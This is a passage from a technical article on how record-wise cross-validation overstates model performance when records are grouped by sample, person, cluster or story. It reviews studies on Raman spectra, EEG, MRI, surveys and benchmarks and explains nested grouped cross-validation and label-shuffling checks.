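The leave-one-out error is lowest for the largest model, whose true error is more than four times that of the smallest. But the leave-one-out error barely changes at first, and six useless features lower it by only 0.01. A chemist who adds a component only when the error clearly improves would stop early and do no harm. The guide to the pls package does this with the gasoline data, keeping two components although the minimum is at eight. This habit protects less when the samples differ more in ways that only replicates share. In the earlier example, where all 9 units were of that kind, six useless features lowered the leave-one-out error by 0.7, which could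 pass for a real improvement.

### A test on single-cell spectra

The most direct evidence on real spectra, a Raman study by Guo and colleagues, suggests that the choice of folds makes little difference to tuning. The study's design separates the two harms. The researchers measured 1,553 cells from two breast cancer lines and one leukaemia line, and trained models to tell one of the breast cancer lines from each of the other two lines. A replicate in this study is the set of cells of one type measured on one day, nearly 60 cells on average.

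An outer loop held out each of the nine replicates in turn as test data. An inner loop used the other eight to choose the number of components, between 3 and 50, with either eight random folds or one fold per replicate. The components came from PLS or principal component analysis (PCA), and a linear classifier then separated the cell types. Comparing the inner and outer accuracies shows whether the inner figure is too high, and comparing the outer accuracies of models tuned in different ways shows whether one way of tuning produced a worse model.

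Random folds overstated the inner accuracy, but the models tuned on them were about as accurate on the held-out replicates as those tuned on folds of whole replicates. Guo's *Chemometrics and Statistical Analysis in Raman Spectroscopy-based Biological Investigations* (2018) gives p-values between 0.36 and 0.92 for the comparisons of tuning methods on the harder task, separating the two breast cancer lines. Guo and colleagues explain that the leak raised the accuracy for all numbers of components (L, in the notation above, was roughly constant), so the ranking of those numbers could still be informative.

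That explanation is plausible for these data, but the test could easily have missed a real difference. The nine held-out replicates gave only nine pairs of accuracies to compare. If one way of tuning were truly better by half the standard deviation of the paired differences, a paired t-test on nine pairs would detect it only about one time in four. The Wilcoxon test they used would do no better on normally distributed differences.

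The held-out replicates were also not fully independent. Guo and colleagues grew each cell type only five times but measured it on nine days, so some test cells must have come from the same culture as training cells. This could hide part of the harm, because a model that had adapted to one culture would still do well on other cells from it.

The models were also fairly resistant to the problem. All the classifiers were linear, and the study examined only one setting, the number of components. Each day's measurements included all three cell types, so recognising the day didn't reveal the cell type. In the nearest-neighbour example, by contrast, recognising the sample is almost enough to predict the answer. The study is good evidence that random folds don't always ruin the choice of the number of components, but it doesn't rule out serious harm to more flexible models.

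### Tuning on spatial data

Ecologists face the same choice when neighbouring locations resemble each other. *Performance evaluation and hyperparameter tuning of statistical and machine-learning models* (Schratz, Muenchow and colleagues, 2018) recommends spatial folds for both tuning and estimating error. The study predicted a fungal disease in 926 pine trees in the Basque Country. A random forest had an AUC of 0.699 with spatial folds, and random folds overstated this by 0.213. The gap shows how much random folds can distort the error estimate, but it is not evidence that tuning with them leads to worse hyperparameters.

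The best model in the study was a generalised additive model, which adds up one smooth curve per predictor. Its AUC was 0.708 even though the software chose the smoothness of the curves without regard to location, so the non-spatial choice evidently did this model little harm. The nearest-neighbour model was also partly protected, because Schratz and colleagues searched only between 10 and 400 neighbours, which excluded the very small values that benefit most from close neighbours.

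Results are also mixed in more recent work on predicting where species occur. In one set-up tested in *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling* (2025), large spatial blocks led to the highest average AUCs, 0.755 and 0.766. Performance varied less between types of fold when the models were retrained on all the data.

Together, these studies document wrong error estimates better than wrong choices of model. The wrong choice of model is certain in theory and easy to produce in simulations, but how much harm it usually does in practice remains unclear. The danger should be greatest when replicates are nearly identical, the candidates include very flexible settings and the analyst picks the setting with the lowest cross-validation error. Keeping each sample's replicates in the same fold during tuning takes almost no extra work, so there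 is little reason to take the risk.

### Preprocessing inside or outside the loop

Guo and colleagues also tested the mistake of computing the components once, before the inner loop, instead of separately for each inner training set. With PLS this severely inflated the inner accuracy, because PLS had already used the class labels of the validation cells. Grouping the inner folds by replicate didn't help, and gave inner accuracies similar to those from random folds. PCA ignores the labels, so computing it too early mattered less than it did with PLS, and less than the type of fold. Neither the type of fold nor the position of this step had a significant effect on how well the tuned models did on held-out replicates.

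Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* that preprocessing choices are hyperparameters too, and that many researchers tune them by hand without realising it. A chemist who tries three smoothing widths with each of two scatter corrections, then keeps the combination with the lowest error, has compared six models. If the chemist reports only that combination, readers cannot tell that its error is the lowest of six.

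Some steps, such as taking a logarithm, are safe to apply before the split because they treat each record separately. But an analyst who decides whether to take logarithms by comparing cross-validated errors is still tuning, and that decision belongs in the inner loop.

### Nested grouped cross-validation

Nested grouped cross-validation avoids both harms by using an inner loop to choose the settings and an outer loop to estimate the error, with whole groups held out in each. For Malik's 30 samples with three spectra each, it could work as follows:

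1. Deal the 30 samples into ten outer folds of three. Set one fold aside, which leaves 27 samples with 81 spectra.
2. Deal those 27 samples into nine inner folds of three.
3. For each candidate setting, fit the preprocessing and the model to 24 samples and predict the other three. Do this for all nine inner folds and average the errors.
4. Choose the setting with the lowest average error, or the simplest one that is nearly as good. Refit everything with that setting on all 27 samples.
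5. Predict the three samples set aside in step 1 and keep their errors.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 for the other nine outer folds. The pooled errors from step 5 give the estimate to report.
7. To build the final model, choose a setting once more by grouped cross-validation on all 30 samples, then fit the model to all of them.

The selected hyperparameters may differ between outer folds. This is acceptable because the outer loop estimates the error of the whole procedure, including the selection. If the selected values vary widely, the data do not determine the hyperparameters well.

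Baygin and colleagues count K_o × (K_i × c + 1) fits for K_o outer folds, K_i inner folds and c candidates. Ten candidates would take 10 × (9 × 10 + 1) = 910 fits here, plus those for the final model. This requires little computation for PLS, particularly since one fit with ten components also contains the nine smaller models.

The outer loop is necessary even when every sample has only one record. The lowest of several noisy error estimates tends to be too low, because it is the lowest partly by chance. Jonathan, Krzanowski and McCarthy (2000), in *On the use of cross-validation to assess performance in multivariate prediction*, measured this in simulations with 50 predictors and independent rows, using 1,000 further cases to find the true error. With 70 or 100 rows, the lowest tuning error was close to the true error. With fewer rows it was clearly too optimistic, somewhat more for PLS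 than for ridge regression. Nested cross-validation remained accurate down to about 30 rows, but was also biased with 20 or 10. The bias can change which method looks better. With 70 rows, the tuning error was slightly lower for PLS, while the errors from nested cross-validation and the test cases were both lower for ridge regression.

Grouping only the outer loop gives an honest estimate but can still lead to a bad model. The nearest-neighbour example shows what each combination does, when record-wise folds leave out one record and grouped folds leave out one sample:

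| Inner folds | Outer folds | Chosen k | Reported squared error | True error on a new sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-wise | Record-wise | 2 | 1.5 | 19.5 |
| Record-wise | Grouped | 2 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Grouped | Record-wise | Largest available | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Grouped | Grouped | Largest available | 10.3 | 10.3 |

In the second row, the analyst learns that the model is poor, but may blame the spectra or the algorithm when the cause is the inner folds. The inner folds are easy to get wrong because tuning software often has its own default folds, as in White and Power's EEG experiment.

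The inner folds should imitate the same future case as the outer ones, so if the outer loop holds out days, the inner loop should too. Castruccio (2026), in *Re-entering Thirty Years of Spatial Prediction Contests and Designing the Next*, applied this idea when tuning 25 methods on data from past competitions. He chose inner folds whose held-out points were as far from the remaining data as the real test points were from the training data. He used random folds for most of the competitions, because their test locations lay among the training ones, and cloud-shaped folds for satellite temperatures hidden by clouds.

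Nested cross-validation is difficult with very few groups. With three plates of yeast, holding out one leaves two for the inner loop, so each inner model trains on a single plate, which contains no information about how plates differ. In that case, it is better to choose the hyperparameters in advance, from earlier studies or separate data, and use all three plates to estimate the error.

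## What decides how large the overstatement is

Record-wise cross-validation has overstated performance by anything from less than a thousandth of an AUC point to half the scale. The overstatement is larger when a model can recognise groups whose records have similar outcomes, and when outcomes are hard to predict for new groups.

### How recognisable the groups are

The drone signals that Shulman simulated, where the first of 20 features separates the classes and each recording has its own offset in the other 19, show the effect of recognisability on its own. Each record is

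x = m_y + ν_r + ε

Here m_y is the average of class y, ν_r is the offset of recording r, and ε is noise with a variance of 1. The offsets have a standard deviation of λ in each of the 19 features. Shulman drew them without regard to class, so they contain no information about the class of a new recording. The best possible accuracy on a new recording is therefore Φ(Δ/2), where Δ is the distance between the class averages in the first feature and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. He chose Δ to make this accuracy about 0.65.

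With eight recordings per class, he trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and averaged the results over ten simulated data sets. The scores are balanced accuracies, meaning the share of correct answers averaged over the classes, so guessing gives 0.5. The ICC of the 19 features follows from λ as λ²/(λ² + 1):

| λ | ICC of the 19 features | Record-wise folds | Whole recordings held out | Gap |
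|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.628 | 0.617 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.735 | 0.600 | 0.135 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.903 | 0.566 | 0.337 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.995 | 0.515 | 0.480 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.000 | 0.497 | 0.503 |

Even an ICC of 0.20 produces a sizeable gap, because the forest can combine the features. When λ is 0.5, two recordings typically differ by 0.7 noise standard deviations on any one feature, but by 3.1 across all 19. A spectrum has many more features. Neighbouring wavelengths are strongly correlated, so they add less than independent features would, but a sample can still be easy to recognise even if no single wavelength is enough to identify it.

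Shulman's theory predicts a gap of 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 once the model recognises every recording. The simulated gap reaches 0.50 because strong recording effects not only raise the record-wise score but also lower the grouped score, from near the best possible value to chance. The model itself gets worse because, with only 16 recordings, large irrelevant offsets differ between the classes by accident, and the forest learns these differences instead of the one useful feature.

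### How many groups a model can memorise

If the offsets are large, the records of each recording form a tight cluster. A model can then get nearly every record right by separating the cluster centres according to their labels. Shulman uses a theorem published by Thomas Cover in 1965 to calculate when a linear classifier can do this. For N points in p dimensions with no special alignment, the share of all possible two-class labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

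C(N, p) = 2^(1 − N) × Σ (N − 1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to p − 1

When N is at most p, this share is 1, so a linear classifier can fit any labels, including random ones. At N = 2p it is exactly one half. In the simulation, p is 19 and N is twice the number of recordings per class, so memorisation is certain with up to nine recordings per class. Its probability is 86% with 16 per class, 50% with 19, and below 0.1% with 32. By Shulman's own formula, this decline is more gradual than the collapse he describes once the recordings outnumber the features.

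The forest memorised the recordings even when a linear classifier could not. With λ = 2, its record-wise score was 0.999 with two recordings per class, 0.995 with eight and 0.972 with 32. Increasing the number of recordings sixteenfold lowered the inflated score by less than three percentage points, but it narrowed the 95% interval of the grouped estimate from ±0.134 to ±0.030.

Malik's spectra probably have a hundred or more wavelengths, far more than his 30 samples, so memorisation is certain in principle. Even a linear model could have matched the samples to arbitrary labels if he had wanted to sort them into two classes.

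### Eight usable drone recordings

Shulman also tested the theory on DroneRF, a public collection of radio signals. Two receivers had captured the lower and upper halves of the frequency band at the same time, so he treated the two halves of a flight as one recording. This left four recordings of the AR drone, four of the Bebop, one of a third drone and one of background noise. A type with a single recording cannot supply both training and test data when whole recordings are held out, so only eight recordings could be used for telling drone types apart.

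He scored the classifier by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 combines the share of its records that the classifier finds with the share of the classifier's assignments to that class that are correct. Macro-F1 was 0.74 with record-wise folds but 0.46, no better than guessing, when he left out one recording at a time.

A second analysis in the same paper gives 0.53 when the two halves of the band count as separate groups and 0.52 when they are merged. The merged figure should match the 0.46, since the grouping is the same, but Shulman doesn't explain the difference or say which fold scheme the second analysis used. A different number of folds could account for it. Holding out one recording leaves its type under-represented in training, a bias like the one that pushed some of White and Power's shuffled scores below 50%. Folds that hold out one recording of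 each type would avoid this bias.

Both figures are compatible with guessing. The published interval for the lower figure, 0.44 to 0.47, is much too narrow because Shulman calculated it by resampling individual predictions, even though the data contain only eight independent recordings.

The record-wise score is also only 0.74, although the theory predicts near-perfect memorisation for eight recordings and about 20 features. Shulman attributes this to the forest being nonlinear, but nonlinearity should make memorisation easier. A more likely reason is that the recordings overlap in these features, so the offsets are not large compared with the noise, whereas the theory assumes they are.

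### Whether all records of a group have the same label

A classifier benefits most from recognising a person when that also reveals the answer. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, compared two tasks that differ in this respect. The first used EEG recordings from 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia and 49 with memory complaints but no measurable impairment. The researchers cut the recordings into two-second segments and trained a neural network whose design they copied unchanged from an earlier study. Its accuracy was 99.8% when segments were split at random and 53.0% when whole people were held out. The 95% interval for the second figure, 43.1% to 64.8%, includes the 50% expected from guessing. The people with dementia were on average ten years older, so even a reliable sign of age in the signal would have helped the network,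 but it evidently did not learn one.

In the second task, a different network had to detect epileptic seizures in 1.5-second segments from 14 patients. Accuracy fell from 79.1% to 65.1%, a drop of 14 percentage points compared with 47 in the first task. Every patient contributed equal amounts of seizure and non-seizure data, so recognising the patient did not reveal the label. Brookshire and colleagues suggest that the network may still have learned what seizures look like in each patient, or benefited from several segments of the same seizure. The network could also have inferred the label by recognising a continuous stretch of signal, because the non-seizure segments all came from the beginning of a patient's recordings and each stretch therefore had only one label.

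Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, extended the comparison to five ways of splitting the data, four networks and more than 100,000 trained models. Two tasks were diagnoses, with one label per person: Parkinson's disease against healthy controls (81 people), and Alzheimer's disease against frontotemporal dementia and healthy controls (88 people). In the third task, 106 people each moved their left fist, moved their right fist and imagined each movement, and the network had to identify which of the four they were doing. The table gives median F1 scores, first with ten random folds and then with ten folds of whole people. The parameter counts are for the dementia task.

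| Network | Parameters | Parkinson's disease | Dementia | Fist movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 2,100 | 0.99 → 0.79 | 0.98 → 0.55 | 0.57 → 0.55 |
| ShallowConvNet | 35,000 | 1.00 → 0.85 | 1.00 → 0.59 | 0.64 → 0.54 |
| DeepConvNet | 276,000 | 1.00 → 0.52 | 1.00 → 0.55 | 0.65 → 0.56 |
| T-ResNet | 1.1 million | 0.85 → 0.76 | 0.78 → 0.45 | 0.48 → 0.47 |

The average drop is 0.23 for Parkinson's disease and 0.41 for dementia, but only 0.06 for fist movements. The individual figures are uncertain. When Del Pup and colleagues repeated the Parkinson's task with five random seeds, DeepConvNet's median balanced accuracy on held-out people ranged from 53% to 74%.

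To find out which of the two estimates was wrong, Del Pup and colleagues repeated both procedures ten times, each time setting aside a further tenth of the people. Compared with the scores on those people, the record-wise scores were clearly too high, most of all for the two diagnoses.

The grouped scores in the table are also somewhat too high. Training stopped when the error on the held-out people stopped improving, and the score was then computed on those same people. Using separate people to decide when to stop lowered ShallowConvNet's score for Parkinson's disease from 0.85 to 0.76. This second leak is smaller than the first, but it affects even studies that group their folds correctly.

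The most recent comparison, *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, 2026), found similar drops in two unrelated groups. It used a random forest with 252 features to identify attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in 121 children and Parkinson's disease in 149 adults. Holding out whole people lowered balanced accuracy from 95.6% to 61.0% for ADHD and from 92.0% to 56.2% for Parkinson's disease.

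Part of this gap comes from overlapping windows rather than from the classifier recognising people. Aggul's two-second windows overlapped by half, so each shared one second of signal with the window before it and the other second with the window after it. His random split put 80% of the windows in the training set, so about 96% of test windows shared signal with at least one training window. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, a study of the same 121 children, reports a drop of more than 24 percentage points for classifiers based on spectral features, compared with Aggul's 35. The size of the overstatement therefore depends on how the signal is processed as well as on the people recorded.

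Such splits are common in published work. Brookshire and colleagues examined 63 studies that used deep learning to detect disorders from EEG and found that only 17 clearly kept each person's data on one side of the split.

### How hard the task is for a new group

When a model recognises the groups and each group has one label, the record-wise score is close to perfect whatever the task. The size of the overstatement then depends almost entirely on how well the model does on new groups. Shulman approximates the overstatement as the error rate on unseen recordings.

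Brain scans illustrate this well. A magnetic resonance image is three-dimensional, and many researchers cut it into flat slices so that they can use networks designed for photographs. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification using 2D convolutional neural networks*, tested three such networks on several collections of scans. They compared folds of single slices with folds of whole people, using nested five-fold cross-validation for both. The table shows accuracies averaged over the three networks:

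| Scans | People | Slices split at random | Whole people held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, ADNI collection | 200 | 95.8% | 68.4% | 27 |
| Alzheimer's disease, OASIS collection | 200 | 96.7% | 67.0% | 30 |
| Alzheimer's disease, small subsets of OASIS | 34 | 99.2% | 55.4% | 44 |
| Early Parkinson's disease, PPMI collection | 200 | 94.8% | 47.7% | 47 |
| Early Parkinson's disease, Versilia hospital | 34 | 95.5% | 49.4% | 46 |
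| OASIS with a random label for each person | 200 | 94.8% | 51.1% | 44 |

The slice-level accuracies do not show whether a diagnosis is moderately difficult or impossible. Accuracy is as high for random labels as for early Parkinson's disease, and both are within two points of the accuracy for Alzheimer's disease.

The OASIS rows also show why small studies overstate more. Going from 34 people to 200 narrowed the gap by 14 percentage points. In this experiment, most of the narrowing (11.6 points) came from better predictions for new people, because the networks had more examples of the disease. Only about 2.5 points came from lower slice-level accuracy, so the larger sample did little to make people harder to memorise.

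Yagis and colleagues point out that their networks overfitted heavily, with training accuracies of up to 100%. Better-regularised networks might have been more accurate on new people, which would have made the overstatement smaller.

At the other extreme, random folds can overstate the score only slightly when the task is easy. *Machine Learning of Raman Spectroscopic Data* (Lilek, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) compared validation strategies on biological samples. In the yeast spectra from Arcadia Science, the species were so easy to identify on a held-out plate that random folds could have added at most 0.03 to the score. Identifying the strain was much harder, and random folds more than doubled the score for that task.

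### How flexible the model is

A flexible model can memorise groups more easily, but parameter count was a poor guide to this ability among the EEG networks. EEGNet has only about 2,100 parameters, yet it scored at least 0.98 on both diagnoses with random folds. T-ResNet, with over 500 times as many, had the lowest record-wise scores in all three tasks. It seems to have learned the training data less well in general, perhaps because of its design or training settings.

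The size of the overstatement depends on whether the model can separate the groups in the data. By Cover's theorem, a linear classifier can do this when there are few groups and many features. Extra flexibility makes a difference once the groups far outnumber the features, as in Shulman's simulation with 32 recordings per class. The method for compressing the features also matters, as Guo and colleagues found with PLS.

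### Health surveys in which the folds made no difference

National surveys usually sample people in clusters, such as selected residents of the same county. In *When Does Survey-Aware Cross-Validation Matter?*, Karim and Hossain (2026) asked whether an analyst can tell in advance if cross-validation has to hold out whole clusters. They propose measuring the ICC of a preliminary model's linear predictor, the weighted sum of a person's characteristics that the model converts into a probability. A high value means the model's predictions are similar for everyone in a cluster.

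To calibrate this measure, they simulated populations of 400 clusters with 60 people each and a yes-or-no outcome that depended on eight characteristics. A single setting controlled both how similar the characteristics were within a cluster and how much each cluster raised or lowered everyone's odds, an effect called a random intercept. They drew 60 clusters at a time, fitted a logistic regression and compared its cross-validated AUC with its true AUC in the remaining clusters. Each figure is an average over 200 samples:

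| ICC of the linear predictor | Optimism of random five-fold cross-validation, in AUC |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.001 |
| 0.21 | 0.003 |
| 0.39 | 0.011 |
| 0.62 | 0.024 |

Cross-validation estimates remained approximately unbiased throughout when each cluster was kept whole within one fold. In further simulations with unequal clusters, survey weights and two other types of model, the optimism also rose with the ICC and was largest for random forests.

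Karim and Hossain then separated the two effects. A random intercept alone caused no optimism, because the characteristics did not indicate which cluster a person belonged to. Clustered characteristics alone caused almost none, because they then accounted for all the similarity in outcomes within a cluster. Record-wise folds leaked only when both were present, as in the simulations by Hornung and colleagues.

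The ICC of the linear predictor stays near zero when the data have a random intercept but no clustered characteristics, which correctly indicates no danger of overstatement. It is high when only the characteristics are clustered, which is a false alarm. An analyst who acts on it loses little, because holding out whole clusters is still valid.

They next applied the measure to three surveys in the United States. The last two columns show the AUC from random folds minus the AUC from folds that keep clusters whole, for the lasso, a regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and for a random forest:

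| Survey and outcome | People | Design effect | ICC of outcome | ICC of linear predictor | Difference, lasso | Difference, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health interviews 2016, severe chronic pain | 32,980 | 1.69 | 0.012 | 0.043 | 0.0000 | −0.0002 |
| Health examinations 2017–18, diabetes | 4,152 | 1.56 | 0.002 | 0.020 | −0.0016 | −0.0038 |
| High-school students 2023, suicidal thoughts | 9,838 | 18.4 | 0.012 | 0.033 | 0.0005 | −0.0002 |

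All the differences are well within the preset margin of 0.01. The only one statistically distinguishable from zero, −0.0038, is in the opposite direction from what a leak would produce. For the student survey, a noticeable difference was also judged beforehand to be plausible only if the ICC of the linear predictor reached about 0.10. The ICC was 0.033 and, as predicted, there was no noticeable difference.

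### Why the design effect is the wrong warning sign

The student survey has a design effect of 18.4, which most survey analysts would consider high, yet the choice of folds made no difference. This is because the design effect and the leak depend on group size in different ways. Recognising a group can reduce the squared error by at most the variance between groups, which is the ICC times the total variance. Adding more records to each group only brings the model closer to this limit. The design effect keeps growing with the number of records per group because it describes the uncertainty of an average.

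| | Records per group | ICC | Design effect | Most that recognition can remove from the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik's spectra, with the assumed ICC | 3 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 90% |
| Large survey clusters | 1,000 | 0.01 | 11 | 1% |

The student survey has about 135 students per cluster and an outcome ICC of 0.012, so the formula 1 + (m − 1) × ICC gives a design effect of only 2.6. Much of the remaining difference comes from the survey's weights, which vary between students and are closely tied to the clusters. Unequal weights make an average less certain but do not help a model recognise individual students.

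The optimism in these simulations is far smaller than Shulman's, even at similar ICCs, mostly because the outcomes differ. In the drone data, the recording completely determines the label, so the label has an ICC of 1. In the strongest setting of the survey simulation, the random intercept has a variance of 1.35, against 3.29 for the noise in a logistic model. It therefore accounts for only 29% of the variation that the characteristics leave unexplained, and every cluster contains people with and without the outcome. A logistic regression with eight characteristics also has little capacity to tell 60 clusters apart.

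Karim and Hossain recommend always using whole-cluster folds when the ICC of the linear predictor is 0.1 or more. That threshold comes from simulations of clusters with mixed labels, so a lower ICC does not show that splitting groups is safe when each group has a single label. If the outcome has a much higher ICC than the linear predictor, they advise comparing whole-cluster folds directly with folds that can split clusters. The extreme case is a diagnosis repeated for all of a patient's records.

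Published ICCs suggest where the overstatement may be large. In the studies that Karim and Hossain cite, the median ICC is about 0.01 for health variables within general practices. Values reach about 0.3 within households, range from 0.1 to 0.25 for academic results within schools, and are as high as 0.71 within villages in poorer countries.

### Shuffling labels to test for recognition

When each person has one label, an analyst can directly measure how much a model gains from recognising people by using the shuffling test that Chaibub Neto and colleagues used to expose the flaw in the voice classifier for Parkinson's disease. The analyst shuffles the labels between people, keeping one label for all of each person's records. If the record-wise score stays well above chance, the classifier can recognise people and scores higher because of it. The share of shuffled scores that are at least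 as high as the score with the true labels is a p-value for whether the classifier has learned anything about the disease beyond recognising people.

Yagis and colleagues effectively ran one round of this test when they used random labels, and their slice-level accuracy of about 95% shows that the networks could recognise almost everyone. The test also works for regression. Malik could shuffle his 30 reference values between samples, giving all three rows of a sample the same new value. If the record-wise R² stayed high, the model would be matching replicates.

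Chaibub Neto and colleagues found that the shuffled scores fell as they included more people, from 22 up to 240 for the voice recordings and 290 for finger tapping. They attribute this to individuals being harder to recognise among more people. However, the larger sets included people with as few as ten recordings, while everyone in the smallest sets had at least 100. Having fewer replicates per person would also have made recognition harder.

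The p-value needs a reasonable number of groups. Eight drone recordings, four of each type, allow only 70 different labellings. Swapping the two labels throughout gives an equivalent problem, so the true labelling always scores the same as its mirror image. The p-value therefore cannot be lower than 2/70, or about 0.03.

Subtracting the shuffled score from the true-label score also does not correct the overstatement. If the AUC is 0.95 with the true labels and 0.90 with shuffled ones, the difference of 0.05 does not mean that the classifier would score 0.55 on new people. The classifier already gets most records right by recognizing the person, so a real disease signal has little room to raise the score. Measuring how well that signal works alone requires holding out whole people.

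A simpler check is to train the classifier to predict the group. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, classifiers trained on single movements identified the child with perfect accuracy, and the shuffling test then confirmed that recognising the child had inflated the diagnostic results. The shuffling test is still necessary because recognising a group is harmless if the group reveals nothing about the outcome, as with the yeast plates.

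The shuffling test does not apply directly when one person has records with different labels, as in the seizure data. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest that restricted shuffles might work there but leave this to future research. White and Power used one such shuffle for EEG, shuffling labels by trial, which works because each of their trials had a single label. The equivalent for the seizure recordings would be to shuffle labels between continuous stretches of signal within each patient.

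## Benchmarks with repeated or clustered items

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items on which researchers compare models. The items often come in groups, such as five questions about one passage. If researchers fit a model to part of the benchmark and test it on the rest, related items on both sides of the split bias the score, just as replicate spectra do. Choosing a prompt or a threshold on some of the questions counts as fitting. If researchers fit nothing, as when a finished language model answers a list of questions, there is no split and the average score is unbiased. Its error bar is still too narrow if it is calculated as though the related items were independent.

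### Brain recordings grouped by person and by story

In *Rethinking Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Yin, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined systems that reconstruct language from brain activity. One of their data sets contains brain scans of 345 people listening to 27 stories, and many people heard the same story. Each recording can be grouped by person or by story, and splitting the data by only one of these leaves the other shared between the training and test sets.

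Yin and colleagues trained a published decoder, UniCoRN, under several splits. They scored it by BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of generated words that also occur in the true text. They also tested each model on an additional set that shared no people or text with the training data, and repeated the original test with shuffled brain signals that no longer matched the text:

| Held out together | Shared with training data | BLEU-1 | BLEU-1 on the leak-free set | BLEU-1 with shuffled signals |
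|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random records) | People and text | 50.2 | 17.0 | 48.5 |
| Whole people | Text | 49.6 | 18.4 | 47.4 |
| Whole stories | People | 26.4 | 23.3 | 20.2 |
| People and stories | Nothing | 22.8 | 21.6 | 18.2 |

When a decoder is trained to reproduce stories from brain signals, holding out whole people is hardly better than a random split, although it is the right choice for a diagnostic device. The decoder had memorised the stories from its training data and reproduced them almost as well when given the wrong brain signals. With a random split of records, training for longer at a lower learning rate raised the score to 72.8. Sharing text with the training data mattered much more than sharing people.

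With both people and stories held out, the correct brain signals add fewer than five points to the score. Even the score of 22.8 overstates how well the decoder would work in real use, because the decoder received the correct preceding words at every step of the test. No real user could supply those words, and without them the decoder scored 16.9.

### How to split when two groupings cross

The right split again depends on the target. Suppose ten people each listen to the same ten stories, which gives 100 recordings, and the analyst holds out a fifth of the people, the stories or both:

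| Future record | Training records | Test records | Unused records |
|---|---|---|---|
| New person, known story | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Known person, new story | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| New person, new story | 64 | 4 | 32 |

The 32 unused recordings in the last row pair a training person with a test story or a test person with a training story, so they would leak in either the training set or the test set. Testing every recording once takes 25 rounds, one for each combination of five groups of people and five groups of stories.

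Real tables have gaps because not everyone hears every story. The procedure that Yin and colleagues propose for such data has three steps:

1. Pair each story with one of its listeners, spreading the stories evenly over the people.
2. Divide these pairs between the training and test sets so that no person or story is on both sides.
3. Add back every other recording whose person and story are both on the same side, and discard the rest.

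Yin and colleagues argue that some recordings have to be discarded. This is true whenever shared people and stories link all the recordings, because keeping all of one person's recordings on one side of the split also brings in that person's stories, the other people who heard them, and eventually the entire data set. No recordings have to be discarded if the test participants hear stories that nobody else hears, and Yin and colleagues recommend collecting future test data this way.

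### Seventy-two pictures shown 72 times

Repeated stimuli can also leak when the task is to name a category rather than reconstruct text. In *Repeated Exemplar Leakage in EEG Category Decoding*, Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2024) used electrical brain recordings of ten people looking at 72 pictures, 12 from each of six categories such as human faces and animal bodies. Each person saw each picture 72 times, so a model can name the category by recognising the brain's response to a specific picture.

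Kilgallen and colleagues trained six published models with two kinds of 12-fold cross-validation. In one, every picture appeared equally often in the training and test sets. In the other, the models trained on 11 pictures per category and were tested on the twelfth. The training sets were the same size, so size cannot explain the difference in results.

In a regression across people and models, each percentage point of accuracy above chance with shared pictures corresponded to only 0.66 points with new ones. The best published accuracy on these data was 54.3%, against 16.7% for guessing, so Kilgallen and colleagues estimate that leakage may have inflated it by about 12.7 points. This figure is approximate because it ignores the regression's intercept. Of 19 studies that used the data set, 13 were probably affected.

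Accuracy on new pictures also varied much more, and much of the success came from recognizing human faces. With only 12 pictures per category, even the unbiased estimate is weak evidence about accuracy on other pictures, no matter how many times each person saw those 12.

### Random splits can change the ranking of tabular models

*Beyond IID* (2026) introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 data tables selected from 1,128 candidates. Its curators assigned each table a random, temporal or grouped split according to how someone would use the predictions. To see what the wrong split does, they rescored the models on two grouped tables using random splits. Kendall's tau between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.49 on one table and 0.60 on the other. If there were no ties, the two splits disagreed about which model was better for about a quarter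 of model pairs on the first table and a fifth on the second. The curators chose these tables as examples, so the effect may be smaller on a typical table.

The choice of split also affects how families of models compare. Tabular foundation models are pretrained on many tables and can predict from a new one without further fitting. In BeyondArena, they did best on small tables and tables with random splits but fell behind tuned conventional models on tables with grouped splits, a weakness that random splits alone would not have revealed. After accounting for other properties of the tables, only grouped splits and having more than 100,000 training rows were significantly linked to the rank of the best foundation model.

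Seldon, a later model, ranks second among 42 entries on the 103 tables with random splits but fourth on all 142, according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026). Its developers report the random-split results because their models do not represent temporal or grouped structure.

In BeyondArena, tuning with random inner folds on the temporal and grouped tables did not change the ranking of the models, but inner folds that matched the outer split gave better results on average. This fits the mixed evidence from Raman spectra and ecology.

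On educational data, a model tested on held-out groups sometimes does worse than predicting the mean, which gives a negative R². *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) compared random splits with splits by groups such as schools or courses. With grouped splits, the R² of a linear model fell from 0.438 to −0.060 on a data set on entrance exams and from 0.242 to −0.097 on another data set on students. The score fell by only 0.062 on a large data set that included assessment results and online activity, which are closely related to passing the course.

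### Related proteins in tests of drug binding

Drug designers want to predict how strongly a small molecule (ligand) binds to a protein. Many researchers train models on the PDBbind database and test them on a separate benchmark, CASF. No protein-ligand complex is in both sets, but *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (Graber, Stockinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that 49% of the CASF complexes had a close match in the training data.

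Graber and colleagues removed these matches, which made up 4% of the training complexes, and then another 7.8% that were redundant within the training set. They retrained several models and compared their errors on the 285 complexes of CASF2016. The errors are RMSEs on a logarithmic scale where one unit is a factor of ten in binding strength:

| Method | Original training data | Filtered training data |
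|---|---|---|
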